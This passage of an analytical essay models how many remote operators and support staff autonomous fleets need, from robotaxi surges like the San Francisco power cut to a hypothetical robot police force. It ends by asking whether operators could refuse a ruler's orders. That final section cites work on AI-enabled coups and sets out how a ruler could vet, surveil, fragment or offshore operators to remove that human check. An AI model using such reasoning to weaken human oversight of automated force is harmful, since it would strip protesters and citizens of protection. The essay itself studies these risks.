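If the event affects a fifth of the machines, the larger fleet takes twice as long to recover because it has fewer spare operators per machine. If the event affects only 200 machines in one city, the larger fleet recovers three times as fast because operators who normally serve other cities can help. The last two rows use the staffing that keeps operators busy only 70% of the time. The extra staffing protects operators' attention, and it also roughly halves the smaller fleet's recovery time and cuts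 the larger fleet's by more than two-thirds.

Staffing for the surge would be expensive. To start helping all 200 machines within two minutes, the company would need 100 operators for them and about 27 for the rest of the fleet. That is about 127 people on duty instead of 40, or about 635 employees instead of 200, and most of the people on duty would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Operators can also become unavailable at the same time. Nalevanko's letter for Zoox cites a fire drill as one reason to have more than one centre. If a company with 1,000 machines has 20 operators in each of two centres, and a drill empties one centre for half an hour, about 160 machines will be waiting by the end. A second centre is a good safeguard only if it has enough spare operators to take over the first centre's work.

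### Requests that arrive in batches

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how many staff are needed when requests arrive in groups. In their design, a car approaching something confusing sends its situation to a support centre. Software there simulates many ways the scene might develop and gives each one to a different person, who picks or draws a path, so that the car has an answer ready for whichever version happens. One car's request might occupy hundreds of people for about a minute.

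One study modelled a fleet of taxis that each drove 70,000 miles a year and needed help once every 5,205 miles, the rate at which Cruise's test cars had disengaged from automated driving in San Francisco in 2018. Each task took one minute on average, and tasks could outnumber operators at most 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 taxis, the support centre needed at most one operator per taxi, even if each request created 500 tasks.

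In that example, a thousand taxis would make about two requests an hour, and two batches of 500 one-minute tasks would keep only about 16 operators busy on average. But each batch would need 500 people at once, so meeting the 0.1% target would take between 500 and 1,000 operators, while the square-root rule would suggest 20. Daw and colleagues warn that treating batches as a higher rate of single requests always leads to too few staff.

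In the model, doubling the size of the batches exactly doubles the staff needed, while doubling the number of batches less than doubles it. For example, drivers in Los Angeles cover 2.1 times as many miles as drivers in Minneapolis, but Los Angeles needs only 1.8 times as many operators in the model.

When tasks arrive in batches of n, the margin in the square-root rule changes from √A to about √(A × (n + 1) ÷ 2). If the 1,000 machines above always asked in groups of 20, the margin would rise from 6 to 19 and the company would need about 52 operators. The result is the same whether the 20 tasks come from one car or from 20 cars at the same junction. However, the approximation assumes that batches are independent of each other and works poorly when they are rare, so it is not much use for a power cut that happens once in several years.

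The model's request rate was also far too low for later robotaxi services. Cruise's cars opened a remote session every four to five miles in 2023, more than a thousand times the model's rate. The two figures measure different things, because a disengagement in 2018 meant that a safety driver took over from the software, while a session in 2023 could be a quick confirmation. Disengagement rates are therefore a poor basis for estimating remote staffing.

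### If every car in Boston stopped

Goodall (2024) considers a much larger surge in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. In April 2013, police asked people in the Boston area to stay indoors during the search for one of the Marathon bombers. If most cars drove themselves and had no steering wheel, a government could enforce such a request by closing roads on the cars' digital maps or jamming their wireless connections. Passengers who still wanted to travel would need a remote driver.

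Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, estimated that 19,072 remote operators working shifts could support all driving in the United States in normal times. The estimate assumes each car needs five minutes of help every 397 hours, based on Waymo's disengagements in California in 2018. Americans drive about 101 billion hours a year, so on average about 12 million cars are on the road at any moment, 147,000 of them in Boston. If all of Boston's cars needed a driver at once, there would be nearly eight cars for every remote operator in the country.

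The real shortage would probably be worse. If the 19,072 operators are everyone on the payroll, only about 3,800 would be on duty at a time, because they work shifts. Each would have 39 stranded cars in Boston alone, and remote driving takes an operator's full attention. A five-minute request every 397 hours implies a fan-out of more than 4,700, far above anything a robotaxi company has reported. A more realistic request rate would mean many more operators, but still far fewer than one per car.

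Goodall does not expect companies to employ one operator per car, because that would save little compared with having a driver in the car. Machines in any fleet with a high ratio of machines to operators therefore have to be able to stop safely and wait for help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go.

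Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the problem to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests caused by the power cut. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the backlog of requests delayed answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

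Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told city supervisors that the cars had little trouble in the early stages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By evening, they were reaching more dark junctions and sending more requests than the assistants could handle. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo reported 829 vehicles in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the worst period. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

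Some accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) referred to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, to more than 1,500 stalled ones. By Waymo's count, about half that many cars stopped, nearly twice each on average.

Simple arithmetic would predict the delays. If Waymo had about 70 agents on duty, as it did two months later, and each of the 829 cars sent one 30-second request at once, the agents would have needed about six minutes to answer them all, even if they ignored every other city. The cars also met one dark signal after another, so a car that got an answer at one junction might soon ask again at the next.

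Waymo told the regulator that more than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Those cars may still have needed help, because the regulator's definition covers cars that could not proceed without outside assistance, including advice from a remote assistant. Most of them probably just got an answer from the assistant late.

The other 4% needed somebody to go to the car. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, and emergency crews moved at least two of the cars. Field crews can also have a backlog, which takes longer to clear. If ten crews had each needed half an hour per car, the 63 retrievals would have taken more than three hours.

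Waymo's emergency hotline had too few people as well. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The event that led the cars to request help also led firefighters and dispatchers to call about them.

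Some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that staff may need to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they could spend time on a car that can't move because the car in front is still waiting for help.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That is mostly right, since Waymo could have foreseen that a big power cut would produce many confirmation requests. But Waymo had also chosen when the software should request confirmation, and its main fix was to change this by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent many requests, but it also removes some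 human checks that Waymo had thought worth having.

Waymo also said it had improved its ability to bring in extra staff, but at a hearing in March 2026 it would not say how many people it had added. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo analyses demand in detail and can increase the number of assistants to match. That works for Friday nights and football matches, but it is much harder for a substation fire, because assistants with the right certification have to be at their desks within minutes.

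### Hail in Beijing

The September 2025 hailstorm in Beijing also stopped many robotaxis at once, but with less disruption. Pony.ai's cars pulled over by themselves. Yu Fei, a remote assistant, told KrASIA that she spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside.

The assistants still had a queue, but the cars could wait in a reasonably safe place. In San Francisco, many cars were waiting at junctions, where each minute held up other traffic. The number of operators a company needs in an emergency depends heavily on whether its machines can wait without doing harm.

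Calling passengers makes the queue longer. If checking a car and calling its riders takes five minutes, one assistant can handle 12 cars an hour, and 120 stopped cars would keep ten assistants busy for an hour. Empty delivery robots could wait until the storm passes.

### Taking machines off the road

A company that can't add operators quickly can run fewer machines instead, as Zoox may do when its assistants are overloaded. Zoox can also call in more assistants or move requests to another centre. In the example of 1,000 machines, parking the 800 that have not asked for help would let 40 operators help the other 200 in ten minutes instead of 35.

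Taking a fleet off the road works best before requests for help build up. Waymo once suspended its service only after its cars had begun to block streets, and it then had to direct them to pull over and bring them back to its depots in waves. In November 2026, it acted sooner. After its cars had caused traffic backups during flooding in San Francisco, it stopped all service in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of more storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

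Mayor Daniel Lurie welcomed that decision. In July he had asked California to set statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, after Waymo cars were involved in Fourth of July gridlock, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). It is unclear whether a shortage of remote assistance contributed to that gridlock.

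A taxi company that parks its cars in a storm loses a day's fares, and most of its riders can find another way home. Parking the machines is of little use to an organisation that needs them most during an emergency. It would have to pay for operators who are idle most of the time, or build machines that can carry on when no operator answers.

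## How many people a robot police force would need

A police force can't park its machines in an emergency. This example gives a rough estimate of how many people a government would still employ if machines did its policing. A country of 50 million people with 300 police officers for every 100,000 people has 150,000 officers. Filling one post day and night takes about five employees, so about 30,000 officers are on duty at any time. In this example, the government dismisses all 150,000 officers and buys 30,000 machines, one for each officer on duty.

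The example assumes that one machine can do everything one officer does, that it never leaves the street to charge, and that it needs as much help as a robotaxi. Each of these assumptions is either untested or too favourable to the machines.

### The size of the force

A force of 300 officers per 100,000 people is ordinary. That was the worldwide median in 2006, according to a 2010 United Nations report. The median was about 400 in West Asia and in Eastern and Southern Europe, and only four countries reported fewer than 100. The data is old, but recent European numbers are similar. Wahl's *Eurostat Statistics on Prisons in 2022* gives a European Union average of 341 officers per 100,000 people for 2020 to 2022. At that rate the example country would have 170,500 officers, and every result below would be about 14% higher. The EU had 1,537,588 officers in 2023, the most in a series that starts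 in 2012, according to Eurostat's *Police, court and prison personnel statistics* (2025).

Countries count police differently. According to the UN report, some include border guards, gendarmes or customs officers, and some count budgeted posts instead of people. Guidance from IADLEST, an association of American police training officials, says that experts strongly advise against using population rates to decide how many police a place needs, partly because the rates don't account for how officers spend their time. That objection matters less here, because the example is about how much of an existing force a government could do without.

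The estimate that a fifth of officers are on duty also holds up fairly well. Police departments calculate something similar to the cover factor. Madison, Wisconsin, calls its version the shift relief factor, which is the number of patrol officers needed to field one officer daily. With three eight-hour shifts, a relief factor of 1.67 equals about five officers per post.

*Police Workforce Comparisons* (2011), by HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports that 61% of officers and community support officers were in visible roles, such as patrolling and answering emergency calls. On average, 12% were in visible roles and available at any one time, which matches the result if a fifth of all officers are on duty and 61% of those are in visible roles. HMIC's *Valuing the Police* (2010) put the share of total police strength that was visible and available at 11%, and found more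 police available on a Monday morning than on a Friday night.

### Operators

If each machine needs its own operator, as a teleoperated humanoid robot does, the government must employ 150,000 operators, one for every officer it dismissed. The table shows how quickly that number falls as each operator handles more machines.

| Machines per operator | Where the ratio comes from | Operators on duty | Operators employed |
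|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full teleoperation | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 6 | Goldman Sachs's estimate for robotaxis in 2025 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 20 | Cruise in 2023, at the upper end | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| 43 | Waymo in February 2026, at most | 700 | 3,500 |

The cover factor hardly matters for this part of the estimate because it cancels out. Dividing the 150,000 officers by five gives the number on duty, and multiplying the operators on duty by five gives the number employed. The number of operators employed is therefore 150,000 divided by the number of machines per operator.

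At the 28 moving cars per agent estimated earlier for Waymo, the force would need about 5,400 operators instead of 3,500. These numbers are for ordinary days, and a force that expected many machines to need help at once would have to employ more operators.

### Support staff

The force would need more staff than the 3,500 operators. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that "humans are still rotating those tires and working on those vehicles", and mentioned fleet operators, technicians and the companies that build chargers. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes rider and customer support as separate from remote assistance in a robotaxi operations centre. A police force would need people, or very good software, to talk to callers, witnesses and anyone a robot had stopped.

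Cruise had about 1.5 workers per vehicle in 2023, including remote assistants. At that ratio, 30,000 machines would need 45,000 workers. At 20 machines per operator, 7,500 of them would be operators and the other 37,500 would be support staff, or 1.25 per machine.

If the force then reached Waymo's ratio of 43 and kept the same support staff, it would have 3,500 operators and 41,000 workers in all. The number of operators would fall by more than half, but the total workforce by only 9%. Even if the robots never needed remote help, the government would still need the 37,500 support staff.

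A bigger fleet might need fewer support staff for each machine. In a cost model for automated public transport, DGITM (2025), a directorate of the French transport ministry, separates costs that grow with the number of vehicles from fixed costs. It assumes that an operator can share its remote and roadside teams with existing services such as supervision and maintenance centres. A police force already has control rooms and garages, so it could probably save something in the same way. But the number of mechanics would still have to grow with the fleet, because each one can repair only so many machines in a week.

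### How robotaxis changed the number of taxi jobs

Researchers at George Washington University have studied this question for taxis more closely than anyone has for police. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) compares the costs of traditional taxi and robotaxi services. It draws on interviews with 27 experts on operations and regulation, observations of commercial robotaxis, and company and government documents to identify the frontline workers a robotaxi service needs. Nurullaeva also collected data from existing taxi companies for the model, according to GW Engineering's *Rethinking the Road* (2024).

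Researchers found that if jobs moved from taxis to robotaxis, total frontline jobs could fall by 57 to 76%. A cut of that size would replace the 150,000 police officers with 36,000 to 64,500 workers. The estimate of 45,000 based on Cruise's ratio, a 70% cut, falls within this range. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because both estimates are based on American robotaxis in about the same years.

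The main staffing assumption in the model is the number of vehicles each worker can look after. Kaplan and colleagues found that a robotaxi's costs are highly sensitive to this ratio when it is low, but that companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly. This resembles the pattern for operators above, where the first few machines per operator save the most. The finding suggests that a fleet of 30,000 machines may not be much cheaper per machine than a fleet of a few thousand.

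*Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, traced where a taxi driver's duties go. The researchers took 11 robotaxi rides in the summer of 2022, interviewed 13 people with knowledge of six companies, and compared the results with two detailed studies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Besides driving, a taxi driver cleans and refuels the car, answers riders' questions, settles disputes between them and deals with accidents. In a robotaxi service, the software takes over only the driving. Service technicians clean and charge the car, "tele-assistants" respond to requests from both riders and cars, and field support agents go out to flat tyres and crashes. Many of the field agents were former safety drivers.

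Mechanics kept their jobs and gained new work on sensors and computers. Some companies still had human dispatchers, who spread the cars around the city so that riders didn't wait too long. Kaplan and colleagues expected dispatchers to become less necessary over time. They thought remote assistance would probably never disappear entirely, although each assistant might serve more cars. Their list of jobs leaves out the people who write the software or label its training data.

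One interviewee thought that hardly any technology could replace "people helping people". Conversational software has improved a lot since that interview, so a machine could now answer many of the questions. Helping somebody up a wheelchair ramp or out of a wrecked car is still much harder to automate.

*A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026) adds government data on occupations and describes three ways in which roles change: distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. The driver's duties are now spread over several jobs, which is a clear case of distributing. The tele-assistant, who looks after both riders and cars, seems to be a case of consolidating. Scaffolding presumably refers to new work that supports the automation. Kaplan and colleagues argue that studies of the driving alone miss these changes in the surrounding jobs. The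 same mistake is easy to make with police, because an officer's job includes many duties besides patrolling.

### Why aircraft give a much larger number

Military drones need so many more people that a robot police force staffed at the same rate would be absurd. Keeping one Predator over its area around the clock took about 170 people. At that rate, 30,000 police posts would need 5.1 million people, or a tenth of the country's population. Even at the US Army's lower rate for the Gray Eagle, 43 to 51 people for a comparable patrol, they would need 1.3 million to 1.5 million.

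Filling a post with human officers takes five people, so a machine saves labour only if it needs fewer than five. Cruise's ratio gives 1.5 people, and the George Washington University study gives 1.2 to 2.15. The Predator needs far more than five, partly because its bases are distant and it uses many analysts.

A police robot would probably need a support staff closer in size to a driverless taxi's than to a Predator drone's, since it would work near its depot and need no runway crew. But a driverless taxi is an ordinary car with extra equipment, and car makers have had more than a century to make cars reliable. A legged robot has dozens of motors and joints, and no company has published how many mechanics a large fleet of them needs. If each police post took five people in total, about a thirtieth of the Predator's number, the government would save nothing.

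### Which assumption matters most

The whole estimate fits in one formula:

workforce = 30,000 × *a* × (5 ÷ *r* + *s* × *k*)

Here *a* is the number of on-duty machines needed to replace one on-duty officer, and *r* is the number of machines per operator. The government owns *s* machines for each one on duty, because some are always charging or under repair, and it employs *k* support staff for each machine it owns. With *a* = 1, *r* = 20, *s* = 1 and *k* = 1.25, the formula gives the 45,000 workers calculated from Cruise's ratio.

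The table shows the result when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Starting value | Workforce if halved | Workforce if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines per operator (*r*) | 20 | 52,500 | 41,250 |
| Support staff per machine owned (*k*) | 1.25 | 26,250 | 82,500 |
| Machines owned per machine on duty (*s*) | 1 | Not possible | 82,500 |
| Machines to replace one officer (*a*) | 1 | 22,500 | 90,000 |

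The number of people needed depends most on how many machines it takes to replace an officer, because that number multiplies everything else. If it takes more than 3.3 machines, the robot force employs more people than the police force did. Maintenance and spare machines have the next largest effect. The number of machines per operator has the smallest effect, although companies and journalists discuss it most.

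That ranking is true only once the machines are fairly independent. At one machine per operator, the workforce would be 187,500, more than the force it replaced, because the machines need support staff as well as operators. A robot that succeeds at about half its tasks might allow three machines per operator, which would reduce the workforce to 87,500. Going from one machine per operator to 20 removes 142,500 jobs, while removing the remaining operators eliminates only another 7,500.

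The starting value for spare machines is the least realistic of the four. A robot that charges for an hour after every hour of work needs a second robot to cover for it, so *s* is 2. At Waymo's ratio of 43 machines per operator, the force would then employ about 78,500 people, of whom 3,500, or 4%, would be operators. That total may be too high, since a robot that works half as much should need fewer repairs. With four machines for every one on duty, as in a Predator patrol, and the starting ratio of 20 machines per operator, the force would employ 157,500 people.

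Faster charging or swappable batteries could therefore reduce the number of workers needed more than better software would. A government that wanted a small workforce would also gain a lot from simple machines with few parts to break, such as wheeled robots and fixed cameras, if it could accept their limits.

### Police work away from the street

A street robot would replace only some of the force. HMIC's *Demanding Times* (2011) found that besides the 61% of officers in visible roles, 21% did specialist work such as criminal investigation, 14% worked in the "middle office", which includes custody and intelligence, and 5% worked in support jobs such as finance. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

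At those proportions, the example country has 91,500 officers in visible roles and 58,500 in other jobs. Machines would take over 18,300 street posts and, at 1.5 workers per machine, would need about 27,500 people. With the other 58,500 officers still at work, the force would need about 86,000 people, a cut of 43% instead of 70%.

Police forces also employ many civilians. HMIC's *Where are the police?* (2010) counted about 143,800 full officers and 82,190 civilian support staff in the 43 forces of England and Wales. At the same ratio, the example country would have about 86,000 civilians in addition to its 150,000 officers. Replacing only the street officers would cut the total workforce by 27%, from about 236,000 to 172,000. The roughly 4,600 operators would make up less than 3% of the remaining workforce.

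This figure is probably too high for a government also willing to automate its offices. Much of the work in investigations, intelligence and finance is done at a desk, and software could do a good deal of it without a robot. Guarding prisoners is different, because somebody has to open the cell doors, bring food and break up fights.

### Arrests, searches and crowds

The robotaxi figures don't cover some kinds of police work. Taxi passengers want to reach their destination, and the job ends when they arrive, but police deal with people who may not want to cooperate.

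The best case for robots is that they could use their time better than officers do. In the shifts analysed in *Unpacking the police patrol shift*, officers spent 41 to 45% of their time on calls and 27 to 38% available for one. The rest went to things like time at headquarters, meals and paperwork. A robot that skipped all of these could do an officer's work in 72 to 79% of the time, which would reduce the original estimate of 45,000 workers to between 32,400 and 35,600.

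If machines only patrolled and people still went to every call, 7,500 to 8,200 officers would be on calls at any moment across the 18,300 street posts. The government would have to employ roughly 37,500 to 41,000 officers to keep that many on calls, even if they were never idle. Many calls need only conversation and a report, so the number could be much lower, depending on how many calls a machine could finish alone.

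Arrests are among the hardest tasks for a robot. It would have to hold a struggling person firmly enough to handcuff them without injuring them, possibly while other people tried to pull them free. Today's humanoids still fail at many simple household tasks, so the government would probably want a person in direct control. If 5% of the robots were being teleoperated at any moment, that would take 1,500 operators on duty and 7,500 on the payroll. This would double the total number of operators at a ratio of 20 robots per operator, and triple it at Waymo's ratio.

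Searching a home raises similar problems. The robot has to open drawers, move furniture and recognise hidden things in a room it has never seen. A search could take hours of an operator's time, whereas answering a robotaxi's request for help usually takes seconds.

Crowds would also damage machines on purpose, which Cruise didn't have to plan for on any large scale when it had 1.5 workers per vehicle. If a crowd disabled 600 machines in one night and each needed 20 hours of repair, the 12,000 hours of work would occupy about 355 mechanics for a week. Field crews would first have to fetch the disabled machines from streets where the machines had just been attacked, and protecting the crews would tie up machines that were still working.

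Surveillance, by contrast, could reduce the number of machines. A government can follow people through cameras, phone records and payments without sending anything into the street, and software can search far more of this material than human analysts can. People might check the software's matches afterwards, much as Amazon's reviewers checked doubtful purchases. If better surveillance let the government do without half of its patrols, the workforce of 45,000 would fall by half, apart from the people who install and repair the cameras. But when the software finds somebody the government wants to detain, a person or machine still has to go and make the arrest.

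## Whether a few operators could still restrain a ruler

In the example above, a government that replaced 150,000 police officers with machines would still employ about 45,000 people, including between 3,500 and 7,500 remote operators. Police and soldiers have sometimes refused to act against a crowd, and these people could refuse too. The hopeful argument is that a ruler whose machines need people can go no further than those people allow. That depends on what refusals have achieved in the past and whether a few thousand people at desks could achieve the same.

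### What refusal has done to rulers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that security forces can overthrow a government, or stand aside while others do, if it antagonises them too much or badly harms the part of the population they come from. AI weakens this check by doing the forces' work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders could replace military and government staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then need no human support to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator already in power who uses a robot army and police to put down uprisings.

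These warnings are mostly about machines that need nobody's cooperation. Today's machines still need some, so part of the old limit might survive.

The best evidence on the old limit comes from *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018), which covers 40 crises between 1946 and 2014. In each, a mostly peaceful movement demanded that a dictator step down, the police could not contain it, and the dictator turned to the army. The table counts the outcomes in the paper's list of cases.

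| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence on protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Refused, or sided with the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of 5 (no data for one) |

Rulers fell within a year in 19 of the 21 cases where the army abandoned them, and in 12 of the 19 where it fought for them. Part of this large gap probably exists because officers are more likely to abandon a ruler who is already losing. The list also leaves out every crisis that the police ended by themselves. Dahl's *Military Defection* (2016) likewise found that protest campaigns were much more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces changed sides.

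Refusal can therefore restrain a ruler, but nearly half of these armies obeyed. Iran's forces obeyed in January 2026, when the authorities put down the country's largest protests since 2009. *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026) gives estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 dead, although other early counts were far lower. The bulletin recorded only one protest in the two weeks to 28 January. Human soldiers do not always prevent a massacre, so operators would have to be compared with how often armies have actually refused.

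### Choosing, paying and watching a few thousand people

Iran didn't have to rely on its regular army because it also had the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Many governments build parallel forces like this from the soldiers most likely to stay loyal, and often give them better pay, equipment and training, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. A specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote in The Insider during the protests that the greatest risk to the authorities was a split in the regular army, which had never been as loyal as the Guard.

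Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, explain why such forces obey. A soldier deciding whether to shoot compares life under the current ruler with life after that ruler falls. Career officers may do just as well under the next government, while the ruler's relatives, clansmen and favourites may lose everything. After the Gulf War, for example, Saddam Hussein created a Special Republican Guard under his younger son and filled it with members of loyal tribes and people from his home region.

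Chin and colleagues scored dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 on five signs of personal control, such as whether the ruler promoted and purged officers for loyalty. Dictatorships with higher scores had fewer uprisings, but more repression once one began. A rise of one standard deviation cut the yearly risk of a major peaceful uprising by 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. If those are percentage points, as such estimates usually are, the effect is large, because an uprising began in only 3.8 per cent of the years studied.

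A small workforce makes this kind of selection much easier. Suppose one police officer in ten would obey any order. The old force of 150,000 would include 15,000 of them, alongside 135,000 colleagues who might hesitate. A ruler who needed 7,500 operators could hire only from those 15,000 and keep another 7,500 in reserve, but could not fill all 45,000 jobs that way.

A smaller force is also easier to pay well. Paying 3,500 operators ten times a police salary would cost as much as paying 35,000 officers, less than a quarter of the old payroll. Vetting is manageable at this size too. Even for a taxi service, Waymo (2026) runs criminal background checks on its remote agents and tests them for drugs when they join and afterwards. A government could add checks on relatives, friends and messages.

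Operators are also easy to watch while they work. A policeman who dislikes an order can walk slowly, look the other way or fail to find the person, but an operator's answers all pass through a computer that can time them and compare them with a colleague's.

The operators needn't be citizens either. Long War Journal (2026), published by a Washington think tank hostile to Tehran, reported that Iran deployed more than 800 fighters from Lebanese and Iraqi militias against the January protesters. Foreign fighters are conspicuous, but foreign operators never have to enter the country, and Waymo's agents in the Philippines show that the work can be done from another continent. Such operators would have no relatives among the protesters. They would also have little to lose if the ruler fell, so by Chin and colleagues' reasoning they might quit as soon as the job became dangerous or the pay stopped.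 Their own government could also order them to stop.

Rulers who give privileges to chosen units lose the loyalty of the rest. Chin and colleagues expect security forces divided this way to splinter under strain, as they did in Libya, Syria and Yemen in 2011. Dahl found that defection was more likely where a ruler had used a broad set of measures to guard against the security forces. In a robot force, the obvious split would be between a few thousand privileged operators and tens of thousands of ordinary mechanics.

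### Whether distance makes harm easier

An operator is never in front of the person the machine hurts, and one might expect this to make harm easier. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, using 205 students and a machine that appeared to crush ladybirds but only made a noise. Some students sat next to the machine and others operated it over a video link from another room. Each had to kill at least two insects and could kill up to ten.

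The remote group killed an average of 4.96 more insects than the minimum and the close group 4.37, but this difference could easily be chance. The remote group did feel less bad about it, scoring 5.06 against 5.91 on a nine-point scale. In an earlier experiment with the same machine, participants clearly killed more at a distance, but there was no clear difference in their feelings. Together, the two experiments suggest that distance has a modest effect on students killing insects.

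In *Distance in War*, Campo (2015), an Air Force officer, reports interviews with more than 100 US Predator and Reaper crew members who had killed by remote control. All of them rejected the comparison with a video game. Almost all (94%) had some psychological response to their first kill, which could be pride or relief as well as distress. About a third of first kills brought negative emotions.

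In Campo's study, 22 people described being told to strike when something felt wrong, then delaying or arguing for another course. They believed they had prevented civilian casualties or other unintended damage. The study also found that 4% disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid it, half of them without telling anyone. Nobody checked the 22 accounts independently, and everyone interviewed had killed at least once, so the study could not include people who had always refused.

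Those 22 people mostly doubted that they had the right target; they were not objecting to the war. An operator whose ruler orders an attack on peaceful protesters knows who the targets are, and would have to object to the order itself. The 4% are a closer comparison, but their refusals changed little because those who spoke up were moved off missions likely to involve a strike, and others flew those missions.

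Other studies of drone crews cast doubt on the idea that distance numbs people. In *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues describe a one-sided "intimacy" that develops when a crew follows somebody for days or months, sees their family and then watches the strike and its aftermath. They cite estimates that 4 to 6% of US drone pilots meet the symptom criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, while 4 to 18% of troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan have high levels of symptoms. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), based on interviews with French crews, disputes the assumption that people kill more readily the farther they are from the target.

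A drone crew member who has watched a family for a month is a poor model for a remote assistant who looks at a street for ten seconds. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by Chinese military doctors, reports that crews who launch strikes feel much more guilt and shame than crews who only do surveillance. The operator's task seems to matter at least as much as their distance.

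An experiment with electric shocks comes closer to the assistant's position. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, paid volunteers a little for each mildly painful shock they ordered for another person. In some rounds the volunteers decided whether to order a shock, and in others they only passed on the experimenter's instruction. In either role, brain regions associated with empathy responded less to the victim's pain than in an earlier experiment where people pressed the shock button themselves.

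The result would worry anyone counting on operators' consciences, but it has two qualifications. In a second experiment, one brain response to the shock was stronger when a robot carried out the order than when a human did, so a machine may make it harder to feel that somebody else is responsible. The scans also covered only 23 people, partly because the researchers had to exclude 12 who gave too few shocks to analyse. Those 12 were the most reluctant to give shocks, so they are the people whose behaviour a theory of refusal should explain.

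A ruler who had read this research would break the work into short tasks, keep operators from following one person for long, and give each operator only one step in the process. Most robotaxi companies already organise remote assistance as short, separate requests to keep costs down.

### Operators who don't know what they are helping

People can only refuse an order if they understand what it is for, and remote assistants often see only a small part of the job. Aurora's specialists, for instance, respond to "triggers" that a truck sends, according to the company's letter to Senator Markey's office. An assistant could tell a police robot which of two doors opens onto a courtyard without being told who is in the courtyard.

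People who prepare training data for AI already work without knowing how it will be used. Global Voices' *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2025) describes a Syrian worker, Fatma, who separated trees from bushes and cars from people in images. Her labels could be used for a camera, a drone or a weapon. In Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found contracts worth $17 million between US military agencies and Appen, an Australian company that pays people around the world for small data tasks. None of Appen's workers were told that they might be working for the military.

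One of them, Ismail, had fled Somalia as a child and was transcribing Somali recordings in a Kenyan refugee camp. The clips were a couple of minutes long and unrelated, and he and his friends used to ask each other what they were for. Some of Appen's military contracts involved Somali, and US forces were fighting in Somalia at the time, but nobody outside the company knows whether the recordings he transcribed went to the military. Nine former managers told the reporters that Appen closely guarded the details of military projects even inside the company.

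Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, shows that workers need to know what their work is for before they can protest against it. According to The Intercept (2019), online workers did tasks for Maven without knowing it, while Google's own staff found out about their company's part and protested. Google then announced that it would not renew the work.

Live operators are harder to keep ignorant than data workers because they see the scene as it happens, and the less of it they see, the worse their answers will be. Even a Waymo agent who could review the scene misjudged a school bus. Operators who live in the country will also hear from relatives and neighbours what the machines have done. A ruler who wants accurate answers from ignorant operators would have a strong reason to put them abroad.

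### What operators could stop

Having fewer enforcers also gives each one more power, at least in theory. At 43 machines per operator, 30,000 machines would have about 700 operators on duty. A decision by those 700 would affect the whole country, giving them more influence than any 700 officers had in the old police force.

One person's refusal, though, would achieve less than it used to. A policeman who won't hit a protester spares that protester, at least until another officer arrives, but if an operator won't answer a machine's question, the system can pass it to the next free operator within seconds. If ordinary requests kept the 700 operators busy 70% of the time, up to 210 could walk out before the rest fell permanently behind. Operators would have to refuse together, which is hard to organise in a control room where the employer can read every message.

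Unrest would help the operators restrain a ruler. If it doubled the number of requests, even all 700 operators could not keep up, and every walkout would lengthen the queue. During San Francisco's power cut, remote assistants quickly fell behind when many machines met the same problem.

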